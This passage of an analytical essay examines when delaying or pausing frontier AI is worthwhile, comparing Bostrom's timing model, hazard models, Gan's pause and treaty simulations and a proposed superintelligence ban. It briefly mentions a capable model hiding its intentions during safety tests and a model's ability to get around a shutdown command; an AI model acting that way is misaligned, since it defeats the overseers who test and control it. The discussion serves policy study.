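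Without discounting, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile is

*(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

At this rate of safety progress, that comes to 18.6%. The initial risk affects how long it takes to reach 18.6%, but not the figure. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is eight months, and if it starts at 15%, there is no reason to wait.

Discounting makes people less impatient here, because most of what they gain from superintelligence is extra life centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years. Bostrom's tables include these results:

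| Yearly fall in AI risk | 20% initial risk, no discounting | 20% initial risk, 3% discounting | 50% initial risk, no discounting | 50% initial risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 142 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
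| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 10 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1 year |

Bostrom points out that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If researchers can remove 99% of the risk in a year, little is left to remove after that. If they can remove only 1% of it, a year's wait lowers a 50% risk by half a percentage point, which does not make up for the deaths in the meantime. Progress at rates in between favours longer waits, because the work takes years but lowers the risk enough each year to justify the delay.

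The last column does not follow this pattern. With 3% discounting, the break-even risk in the go/no-go model is 44%, so at a 50% risk it is better never to have superintelligence than to launch now. Slow progress then means a very long wait, because at 0.1% a year the risk takes 142 years to fall from 50% to 43%. Slow progress therefore favours an early launch only for people who would accept today's risk if the alternative were never to launch.

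Bostrom also considers a case where life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which cuts the 11.3-year wait to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already expect, the wait rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 20.6%. These launches are very dangerous by any ordinary standard, but they come out ahead in the model because people also die while waiting.

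Delay is more dangerous for people with fewer years left to live. With a 50% initial risk, 10% yearly progress and no discounting, the best wait is about four months for someone who expects to live another ten years and nearly thirteen years for someone who expects to live another sixty. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the wait, since people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a later one.

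### Pausing late instead of early

So far the only choice has been how long to wait. When the wait happens also matters, because researchers can learn more about a dangerous system once they have it. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

Before AGI, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. That is why Bostrom's scenarios include a burst of safety progress just after AGI arrives.

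In one of the scenarios, AGI is ten years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, or by 40% in total. The remaining risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives. If the planner could choose both the date of AGI and the length of the pause, the best plan at an initial risk of 20% or 50% would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. At 95%, it would be better to launch around the date when AGI would have arrived anyway.

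This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is a serious challenge to proposals to slow AI down now, since two delays of the same length can remove very different amounts of risk. But the conclusion depends on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also requires developers to stop once they have AGI. Bostrom says the leading company is a few months ahead of its rivals. A company might be able to use that lead for the four months of fastest progress, but not for the year that follows. The calculation also allows ten years of research to be compressed into no time at all, which nobody could really do.

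A fixed pause is also worse than one that depends on evidence. In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their AGI is, and test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The tests are crude, since a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 30% of the time. Even so, if AGI already exists, developers following the best plan wait an average of 1.4 years for a system that starts at 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that starts at 99%. An economist who models a slowdown as "everything two years later" leaves out the ability to end the pause early or extend it, which is part of a slowdown's value.

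### When a delay lowers the risk

Bostrom and Binder assume that AI gets safer as time passes, but whether it does depends on the kind of risk. State hazard builds up with each month the world spends at a given level of capability. If terrorists can use current models to make a virus and there is no good defence, every extra month at that level gives them another chance. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. A newly trained model might be uncontrollable, and training the same model in the same way two years later would not make that less likely.

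*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with state hazard alone. The total risk is then the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a 0.2% risk of extinction a year. If full-speed progress gets through it in five years, the total risk is about 1%. At half the speed, the stage lasts ten years and the total is about 2%. Slowing down therefore raises the total risk, even though it postpones the dangerous stage and might feel safer at first.

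If progress stops altogether, the hazard never ends and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Long-term survival requires technology to reach a level where the hazard falls towards zero, and faster progress gets there earlier.

With step hazard alone, by contrast, a delay doesn't change the total risk. Ten advances that each carry a 1% risk have a combined risk of 9.6%, whether they take five years or fifty. A permanent stop avoids the remaining steps, but a delay only postpones them. When both kinds of hazard are present, a delay that changes nothing else adds state hazard without reducing step hazard.

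Delay helps only if the extra time leads to better protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a case where safety tools improve every year, regardless of how fast the risky technology advances. In this case, humanity may survive indefinitely if the technology advances slowly enough for the tools to keep up, but if it advances too fast, the total hazard grows without limit and extinction is certain. Delaying AI might help in this way if, for example, governments used the time to build better defences against pandemics.

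Steps can also be riskier when developers rush them. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the December 2025 version of the paper that covers the case where the danger from experiments rises more than proportionally with their pace. Suppose the dangerous stage from before has 1% state hazard over five years and 10% step hazard, and that taking twice as long halves the step hazard because developers test each system more carefully. At half speed, the state hazard is 2% and the step hazard is 5%, so the total falls from about 11% to 7%. The safest pace is a little under a third of full speed, which makes the stage last 16 years and brings the total to about 6%. Going slower than that raises the total again.

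Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of that version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the rate of technological progress that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. This is a strong argument against stopping forever, but it does not show that AI is currently moving too slowly, because the safest pace in the example above is also positive and is far below full speed.

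Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a second reason for optimism about growth. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The hazard can therefore follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling, like pollution in many industrialising countries. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, and the prospect of a better future gives governments a reason to be more careful today. But this all depends on the government being able to control the risk and choosing to do so. They accept that faster progress can increase the danger if policy fails badly enough, or if the speed itself causes risk. Anyone who thinks companies are racing to build AI that nobody can control has reason to think both exceptions apply.

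The size of the hazards matters as much as their kind. A background hazard of 0.1% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk over a two-year delay, so if the delay lowered the risk from AI by even one point, humanity would be more likely to survive. This example counts against the reading of the paper in 2PM, a business newsletter, which concludes that risk "is outrun" and that slowing down usually raises the total probability of disaster.

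*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the background hazard using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. It combines his figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers apart from AI into a risk of about 8% over the century, compared with 10% for AI. If superintelligence would reduce those other dangers, it might be better to build it first. But 8% spread evenly over the century is less than 0.1% a year, so this argument has very little force against a two-year delay, though it has some against a fifty-year one.

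A reader in the discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises a further difficulty. If the hazard is low today but further progress would raise it to a high peak, it might be better to stop progress altogether. With a hazard of 0.01% a year, a world that stopped progressing would take more than 2,200 years to accumulate the same risk as a single 20% gamble. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that such a world would fare worse in the end, but people who care mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer it. This objection supports stopping permanently rather than delay, because a world that pauses and then resumes progress in the usual way faces the same peak in risk.

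### People alive today and future generations

Bostrom's timing model counts only people who are alive now. With safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the best time for them to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Binder's model, which values only humanity's survival, puts the best launch risk at 0.9% for the same rate of progress and a background hazard of 0.1%. If the initial risk is 50%, this means waiting 9 years under Bostrom's model and 38 years under Binder's.

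Bostrom's own earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), supports patience. By Bostrom's summary, it showed that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be best when they make extinction less likely. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of flourishing, so it would justify a delay of almost that length.

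The value of a delay also depends on whether it postpones humanity's end, a point Ord made in 2024 about speeding up progress. Suppose a year of life at today's standard is worth 1, a year after advanced AI is worth 10, and the better era would last 1,000 years without a delay. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance because of an astronomical event, a one-year delay replaces a year worth 10 with a year worth 1, a loss of 9. If the end comes a certain time after advanced AI, perhaps because a later invention destroys everyone, the delay postpones the end by a year too. Humanity then gets its full 1,000 better years and one more ordinary year beforehand, a gain of 1.

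Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but when the future is long, the answer makes little difference to whether a safer launch is worth waiting for. In the example, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about 100. Even with a fixed end date and a background hazard of 0.1%, which adds another 10 to the loss from waiting, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than about 0.2 points of AI risk. In Bostrom's model, if the starting risk is 20%, a year's delay has to remove about two points to be worthwhile.

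Most people's views probably fall between these positions. In a discussion with readers, Bostrom argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, and gave public debt as an example. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

Another reader rebuilt Bostrom's model to test how much a little concern for the future would change, supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk of extinction at launch fell by about two-thirds, from 18.6% to about 6%. The case for a short delay is therefore fragile, because it depends on giving future generations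 almost no weight, and few people would say that they do.

### Preferences and consent

Besides objecting to the neglect of future people, Haggstrom argues that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live but leaves out their preferences about what happens to the world. Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom says it would be paternalism to answer that they misunderstand their own interests, and considers that unacceptable when pursuing long life carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

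Bostrom does discuss concern for others. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may want an earlier one for hers, so these preferences roughly cancel out. Haggstrom observes that this argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

The most practical objection is about consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss this. When a different critic complained that the surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision and can still use an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who may act on it, since a company that launches superintelligence makes the decision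 for everyone.

Delay also raises a problem of consent, because it harms people who may not have agreed to it. A dying man might want to take the risk, but a healthy majority could vote to make him wait. Haggstrom's requirement is still easier to defend, because later voters can end a delay but cannot undo extinction.

An awkward feature of Bostrom's approach is that it entitles each generation to risk the existence of all later ones. A different reader brought this out by asking what would have happened if earlier generations had followed the approach. They too were going to die, so they should have staked everything on any slim hope of immortality, and humanity might not have lasted until now. This overstates the case, since the approach favours a gamble only if it has a good enough chance of success, and earlier generations had no such gamble.

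### Whether the wait would ever end

One of Bostrom's critics argues that any rule that counts only the living is flawed. Suppose a three-year delay is best under the model. A year later, some people have died and others have been born, and the average person again has 40 years left. Another three-year delay should then be best, and again the year after, so the launch never happens.

This is a mistake if safety work goes as planned. In the case with a 50% initial risk, the best wait is 9.4 years. After one year the risk is 45%, and the best remaining wait is 8.4 years. The launch date doesn't change, because in the model the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a set level, and each year of work brings the risk closer to that level.

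The worry is justified if the progress does not happen. Suppose researchers expect to cut the risk by 10% a year but achieve nothing, and everyone keeps the same forecast. Next year the risk is still 50%, and the best wait is still 9.4 years. A government could keep delaying for decades, with a good reason each time. To prevent this, someone would have to measure whether the risk was falling and revise the forecast when it wasn't.

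Bostrom describes two other ways a delay could go on forever. People often put off something frightening when the moment comes, like a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water after deciding to go in. And if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reasons to wait. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant company or an international body might keep postponing the launch.

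Even a small chance that a delay becomes permanent matters. In Bostrom's model, if a launch would be safe, a two-year delay reduces life expectancy by 66 years, and a 5% chance that the delay becomes permanent reduces it by another 65.

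## Which path a real slowdown would produce

People who propose slowing AI down rarely say which comparison path they mean. An economist has to infer it from what would stop, when it would restart, and which companies and countries would have to comply.

### Pauses and speed limits

The most detailed options come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group of AI forecasters published in August 2026. It suggests four rules that the US government could impose on American companies:

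- A temporary pause, in which companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results. That leaves 5% for building better AI.
- A lag, under which only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research.
- A cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

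The pause comes closest to the frozen-capability path, and it could also help today's models spread. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45% of a lab's computing power, so such a pause would more than double their supply. The freeze would be incomplete. The AI Futures Project expects engineers to keep making models cheaper to run, and warns that companies might stockpile training data for later. It also treats the pause as a stopgap until other rules are ready, so the frozen-capability path would describe only the first stage.

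The other three rules lead to a delayed frontier, but they add the delay at different stages of AI progress. Fixed shares of computing power add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The nine-month lag slows progress more at high capability, when each new model would otherwise speed up research the most. The risk cap would ideally slow companies only when they were in danger of exceeding it. The AI Futures Project prefers the cap in principle, because it thinks extra time is most valuable at the later stages, but it doubts that assessors could resist pressure from the companies.

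Amodei's proposal also fits the delayed-frontier path. He writes in the September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he hopes it would buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a global agreement. In November, he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

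Some well-known appeals ask for the means to slow AI development, which would leave the world on the full-speed path until someone used them. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let companies and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies later signed an open letter asking the government to support work on the tools needed for pacing. Fist and Khan point out in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that one has to settle what "pacing" means before judging whether the letter matters for policy.

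A ban on self-improving AI could produce either of two paths. If it only stopped companies from using AI to do AI research, human researchers would keep improving general models and would reach the same frontier later. If it also stopped companies from training stronger general models, it would produce the specialised-AI path.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines a temporary pause on advanced AI development with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would last until a new federal regulator had clear rules in place, according to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

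The economy would seem to follow the frozen-capability path during the pause. Afterwards AI could improve again, but only up to a legal limit. The definition of superintelligence covers AI that performs at a human level or better "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so a system that outperformed every chemist but could do little else would probably be legal. In the long run, the outcome looks more like the specialised-AI path than a delay.

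The dispute is whether today's best models already exceed the ceiling. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

The wording partly supports that argument. Cappelletti describes superintelligence under the bill as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, but the sponsors' summary also includes AI that matches it. The summary doesn't specify how many tasks make a broad range, or whether the human is an average person or an expert. It also covers systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the threshold, so a model might qualify once a programmer connected it to better tools.

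Other parts of the summary suggest that the sponsors expect frontier models to survive. The new agency would monitor them and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to get around a shutdown command. If the ban removed every frontier model, the agency would have little to monitor, and a separate pause on advanced development would be largely redundant.

The two readings lead to very different paths. If the ban reached existing models, companies would have to withdraw them, and the economy would fall below the frozen-capability path towards the no-AI path. The immediate loss might be small, since today's use of AI probably adds less than 1% to GDP, but people would also lose much of the 4% to 13% gain in output per hour that wider use could bring over ten years. Older, weaker models could provide part of that gain.

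The penalties make the broad reading more likely in practice, whatever a court eventually decided. They include up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", so a company unsure whether its model was legal would have good reason to withdraw it. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026, but any ban that defines its target by comparison with humans would have the same drafting problem.

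### Why a year's pause need not mean a year's delay

A paused lab can still receive new chips. If it puts the usual share of its computing power into research when it resumes, it works faster than it would have at the same stage without the pause, and makes up part of the lost time.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* can be used to calculate how far. At full speed, a lab in the model takes 18 months to get from the bottom of Gan's capability index (automated software engineering) to the top (AI that beats top experts). The lab's computing power doubles every six months, and it uses half of that power for capability research. Quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of progress. Better AI also speeds up research, making it ten times as fast by the end for the same computing power.

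Suppose the lab pauses for *d* months, starting in month *s*, and then puts half its computing power back into research. In Gan's model, it finishes in month *T*, where

*2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(s/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)*

For a one-year pause at the start, the right-hand side is 2.83 + 1, and *T* is 23.2. The lab finishes only 5.2 months late. The next table applies the model's equations to other kinds of slowdown:

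| Change from full speed | Month in which the lab finishes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | None |
| Half as much computing power for capability research | 22.1 | 4.1 months |
| One-year pause at the start | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| One-year pause from month 10 | 26.5 | 8.5 months |
| Two-year pause at the start | 30.5 | 12.5 months |
| Capability research cut from 50% to 10% of computing power | 28.2 | 10.2 months |
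| No model better than the first one may help with research | 30.1 | 12.1 months |

The 10% row approximates the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. The group leaves companies 5% for capability research and assumes that published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5%. The last row represents a ban on self-improvement that allows the first model, but none of its successors, to be used for research. Progress continues under that rule, but the lag grows as capability rises.

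After a one-year pause, the lag behind the full-speed path shrinks over time. The first new milestone arrives a year late, the halfway point six months late and the last milestone 5.2 months late. An economist who shifted that whole path back by a year would overstate the delay to the most capable AI and miss that the final stages go by faster.

The length of the delay depends on how many chips arrive during the pause. If computing power doubled in that year instead of quadrupling, the delay would be 8.4 months, and if it did not grow at all, the delay would be the full 12. Investors might well order fewer chips for companies that could not train new models, but they have already committed a great deal of money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August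 2026, many of them lasting years. Computing power would therefore probably keep growing through a short pause, while a pause of several years would give investors time to cut back.

Catching up after a slowdown might be dangerous. The AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" and fears a very fast burst of progress when an international agreement ends. But in Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the lab afterwards spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab then waits with a more dangerous model in use. These results assume that rushing an advance doesn't make it riskier. If it does, a pause followed by rapid catch-up could be worse than no pause.

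### Starting late and following the old path

A lab can also choose not to catch up. Say it starts with 100 units of computing power and would normally use 50 for capability research. After a year's wait, it has 400 units. It can follow its old path exactly, a year late, by using the same 50 units, now one eighth of the total instead of half. The other 350 are free for safety research or customers.

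Gan uses this late start to ask whether a regulator could promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American progress stopped.

The policy that best withstands uncertainty about safety research has two stages. For the first year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety. For the next 18 months, it puts one eighth into capability research and the rest into safety. The risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

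The 13% makes the policy look gentler than it is. For 30 months, the lab's customers could not use even its existing models, so they would be closer to the no-AI path than to the frozen-capability path. Their five-year loss is small only because computing power keeps doubling, so most of the five-year value comes after service resumes.

If safety research is somewhat more productive, a milder version can fulfil both promises. The lab spends only seven and a half months on safety alone, then gives customers 39% of its computing power. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, but they still lose about half of the value over the first two years. The risk is again about 8%.

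These figures all rest on assumed inputs. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example", and guessed that a good risk cap would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan fitted a rate of safety progress to that guess, with each month of ordinary safety research removing 8.3% of all later danger, and describes the results as illustrations, "not estimates". Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. The 8% for the stricter policy depends on safety research being at least 69% as productive as the fitted rate. At half the fitted rate, no policy could keep both promises.

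The starting risk is just as open to dispute. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10% for the danger. The useful result is the one-eighth figure, which doesn't depend on any estimate of risk but assumes that computing power quadruples during the year of waiting.

### Slowing one company

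So far the lab has had no competitors. "Each company can slow its own pace," Rosenbacke and colleagues write. "None can slow the others."

If the leading company stopped training, the frontier would stop advancing only until the next company caught up, and the world would then follow that company's path. One company can therefore delay the frontier by roughly the length of its lead, which Bostrom estimates is a few months.

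Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone a training run is a small example of a slowdown. The delay is short, and other companies can keep training. Even if every company had waited two months at the start of Gan's 18-month period, catching up would have cut the final delay to about three weeks. An economist could reasonably treat the decision as part of the full-speed path. It may still be valuable for safety, and it shows that a company can stop for a while, but it provides very little evidence about the economic cost of a long, general pause.

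Competition also affects how fast each company wants to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize. A lab that speeds up improves its own chance of winning, but all three share the extra danger. In the model, racing labs get from the first milestone to the last in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three labs together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%.

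In the model, when only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the reduction in risk than if every lab did. How the rivals respond depends on the prize.

The 69-month figure is not a forecast of what regulation would do. Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and the common rule counts only the labs' interests, leaving out what customers lose by waiting. The rule is also extremely strict, since by the model's formula a 69-month takeoff requires the labs to cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 0.06%.

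An agreement on safety practices doesn't necessarily slow AI development. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the labs would race as fast as before, because each would still gain as much by getting ahead. The accord could make the full-speed path safer while leaving the world on it.

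### Slowing one country

A government can bind all the companies in its territory, so its lead over foreign rivals limits how long a slowdown can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with two countries. The follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

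A permanent American halt would then delay the world by more than a year, because China would have nobody to copy after catching up. In the model, China's own research runs at only 13% of the American pace for the same capability and date. If the United States stopped for good at the first milestone, China would reach the last one in about month 48, whereas the United States would have reached it in month 18 without the halt. The delay would grow from 12 months at the first milestone to 30 at the last. This result depends heavily on the 81%, which Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's estimates and did not measure.

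The same model suggests that the United States could slow down a great deal without losing its lead over China. Spending about 0.86% of its computing power on capability research would be enough if computing power grew equally fast in both countries. The 5% in the AI Futures Project's example is well above that level, but the 0.06% implied by the common rule is far below it, so a rule that strict would work only if China slowed down too.

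### Slowing both countries

When both countries pause, neither falls behind, so the pause can last longer. But each keeps adding chips, which makes cheating more tempting. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, although the gap in capability had not changed.

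The other side therefore has less and less time to notice and respond. It can compensate with stricter monitoring, but at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. This rises to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. With monitoring costs unchanged, joint safety research lets them sustain the pause for 25.5 months.

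The declining catch-up times follow from the growth in computing power, but the date of 18.9 months is much less certain. It depends on how much each government values survival and control over AI, and Gan says there is no evidence for setting those numbers. The model also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a decisive loss. In the same calibration, a leader that did nothing for three years while the follower cheated would still finish first, because the follower's own research is so slow.

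The safety benefit of a mutual pause is also uncertain. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A two-year pause with continued safety research lowers it to 7% if the first country to finish can then make the other's AI safe too. If it can't, the risk is still 79%, because the other country continues with weaker safeguards.

Some proposals would need an agreement to last much longer. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. An economist who models such a plan as a clean five-year freeze assumes that the two governments have solved the monitoring problem. Limiting the supply of chips would help, because cheating would get easier more slowly.

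Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei sees the need to stay ahead of China as a limit on how far democracies can slow down, and that he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. If he is right, a realistic American slowdown leads to a delay of about a year, and governments would struggle to bring about the ten-year freeze that some comparison paths assume.

### Pauses that outlast their purpose

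A temporary pause might also last too long. Critics of a long AI pause point to other moratoriums that did. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. In the United States, building a nuclear plant remained legal, but strict regulation helped keep nuclear capacity roughly flat for decades after 1990.

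Other moratoriums ended. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under new safety rules. The American government paused funding for certain dangerous virus research in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later. So both outcomes are possible, but we can't estimate their probabilities from a handful of selected cases.

Some features of AI could make a pause hard to end. If companies had to prove that a new model was safe, they might never manage it, because a sufficiently capable model could hide its intentions during tests. The growing stock of chips would also make restarting look more dangerous each year. In 2023, one critic gave a personal estimate of a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Such a wide range is appropriate given how little anyone knows.

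The same critic also argues that a permanent pause would be very hard to enforce. As computing gets cheaper and better methods reduce the amount that training requires, more and more people could afford to break the ban. Stopping them might take intrusive worldwide surveillance. If governments weren't willing to go that far, a supposedly permanent pause could end when someone broke it. The frontier would then be reached later, by whoever was least willing to comply.

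Supporters of a pause reply that many of these objections apply to a badly designed one. They say a proper pause would also stop the growth of computing power and the search for better training methods, so progress would not surge afterwards. They argue that controlling large data centres is no harder than controlling nuclear material. They would rather not set an end date, because they think the pause should last until there is wide agreement that continuing is safe or that the risk is worth taking.

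Stopping the supply of new chips addresses the worry about a burst of progress, but it changes the comparison path. A one-year pause then delays the frontier by the full year. Having no new chips also limits how many people can use today's models, which removes part of the benefit of the frozen-capability path. A pause without an end date may be sensible, but it could last for decades.

Progress might also resume at a lower speed, for instance if every new model needed a licence. Suppose a two-year pause ends on time, but afterwards each year's worth of progress takes 16 months. AI that would have arrived after six years at full speed then arrives after ten, a delay of four years. AI that would have arrived after twelve years arrives after eighteen, a delay of six. The delay keeps growing, so over long periods the lower speed can add more to it than the pause does.

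An economist can represent these possibilities with several paths and a probability for each. If a planned two-year pause has a 90% chance of ending on time and a 10% chance of lasting twenty years, its expected length is 3.8 years. The possible 18-year overrun accounts for 1.8 of those years, or almost half.

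## How far the choice moves the acceptable risk

Jones's second model requires only consumption over time and a death rate, so an economist can use it to calculate how far the risk cutoff moves across all the comparison paths. Jones published cutoffs for only one path, a world without AI that grows 2% a year. The other cutoffs below are new calculations with the same equation and inputs: a discount rate of 1% a year net of births, a death rate of 1%, a year of life worth six years of consumption, and 10% growth with fast AI.

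### The same equation for every path

At γ = 2, the value of a future is

*U = 7/r − ∫ e^(−rt) / c(t) dt*

where *r* is the discount rate plus the death rate, and *c(t)* is consumption in year *t*, with today's set to 1. If the death rate stays at 1%, the first term is 350 on every path. The integral is the deduction for limited consumption. With fast AI it is 8.3, which leaves 341.7.

Two of the other paths show the steps:

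- On the frozen-capability path, suppose that the spread of today's models adds one percentage point to growth for ten years, which is within the range of the productivity estimates. Consumption grows 3% a year for ten years and 2% after that. The deduction is (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.05 = 7.87 for the first ten years and e^(−0.5)/0.04 = 15.16 for the rest. That leaves 327.0, and the cutoff is 1 − 327.0/341.7, or 4.3%.
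- On the delayed-frontier path, consumption grows 2% a year for ten years and 10% after that. The deduction is (1 − e^(−0.4))/0.04 = 8.24 for the first ten years and e^(−0.4)/0.12 = 5.59 for the rest. That leaves 336.2, and the figure for the table is 1.6%.

The specialised-AI path adds another 0.2 points of growth for twenty years, the amount better research tools contributed in RAND's Tool World. Where fast AI halves the death rate, *r* falls to 1.5% on the day the AI arrives, and the future with fast AI is worth 458.0. At γ = 1, a year of life is worth 6 + log *c*.

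| Comparison path | γ = 2, AI does not change the death rate | γ = 2, AI halves it | γ = 1, AI does not change the death rate | γ = 1, AI halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static present (a mistake, shown for scale) | 12.2% | 34.5% | 45.5% | 64.5% |
| No AI, 2% growth | 4.9% | 29.0% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Frozen capability | 4.3% | 28.6% | 35.5% | 58.0% |
| Specialised AI, no medical breakthrough | 4.1% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
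| Same frontier ten years later | 1.6% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Same frontier five years later | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Same frontier two years later | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Jones's own table has 35.0% where this one has 36.4%, because Jones used a γ of 1.01 instead of exactly 1.

The delay lengths match real proposals. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a global halt and treats five years as a short pause that might reduce the risk substantially but "might not be enough". The AI Futures Project wants to spread development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

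### How to read the delay rows

The first four rows give risk cutoffs. Because AI that arrives late can also kill everyone, the delay rows instead give the proportional loss in humanity's chance of survival that is worth accepting to avoid the delay.

Write δ_now for the risk of launching today and δ_later for the risk after the delay. Launching today is better if

*(1 − δ_now) / (1 − δ_later) ≥ U_delay / U_now*

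Suppose waiting would cut the risk from 10% to 7%. Launching now would then lower the chance of survival from 93% to 90%, a relative loss of 3.2%. If γ is 2 and AI halves the death rate, avoiding a ten-year delay justifies a loss of up to 5.8%, so the planner launches now. Avoiding a five-year delay justifies a loss of only 3.1%, so the planner would narrowly prefer to wait if five years were enough to make AI that much safer.

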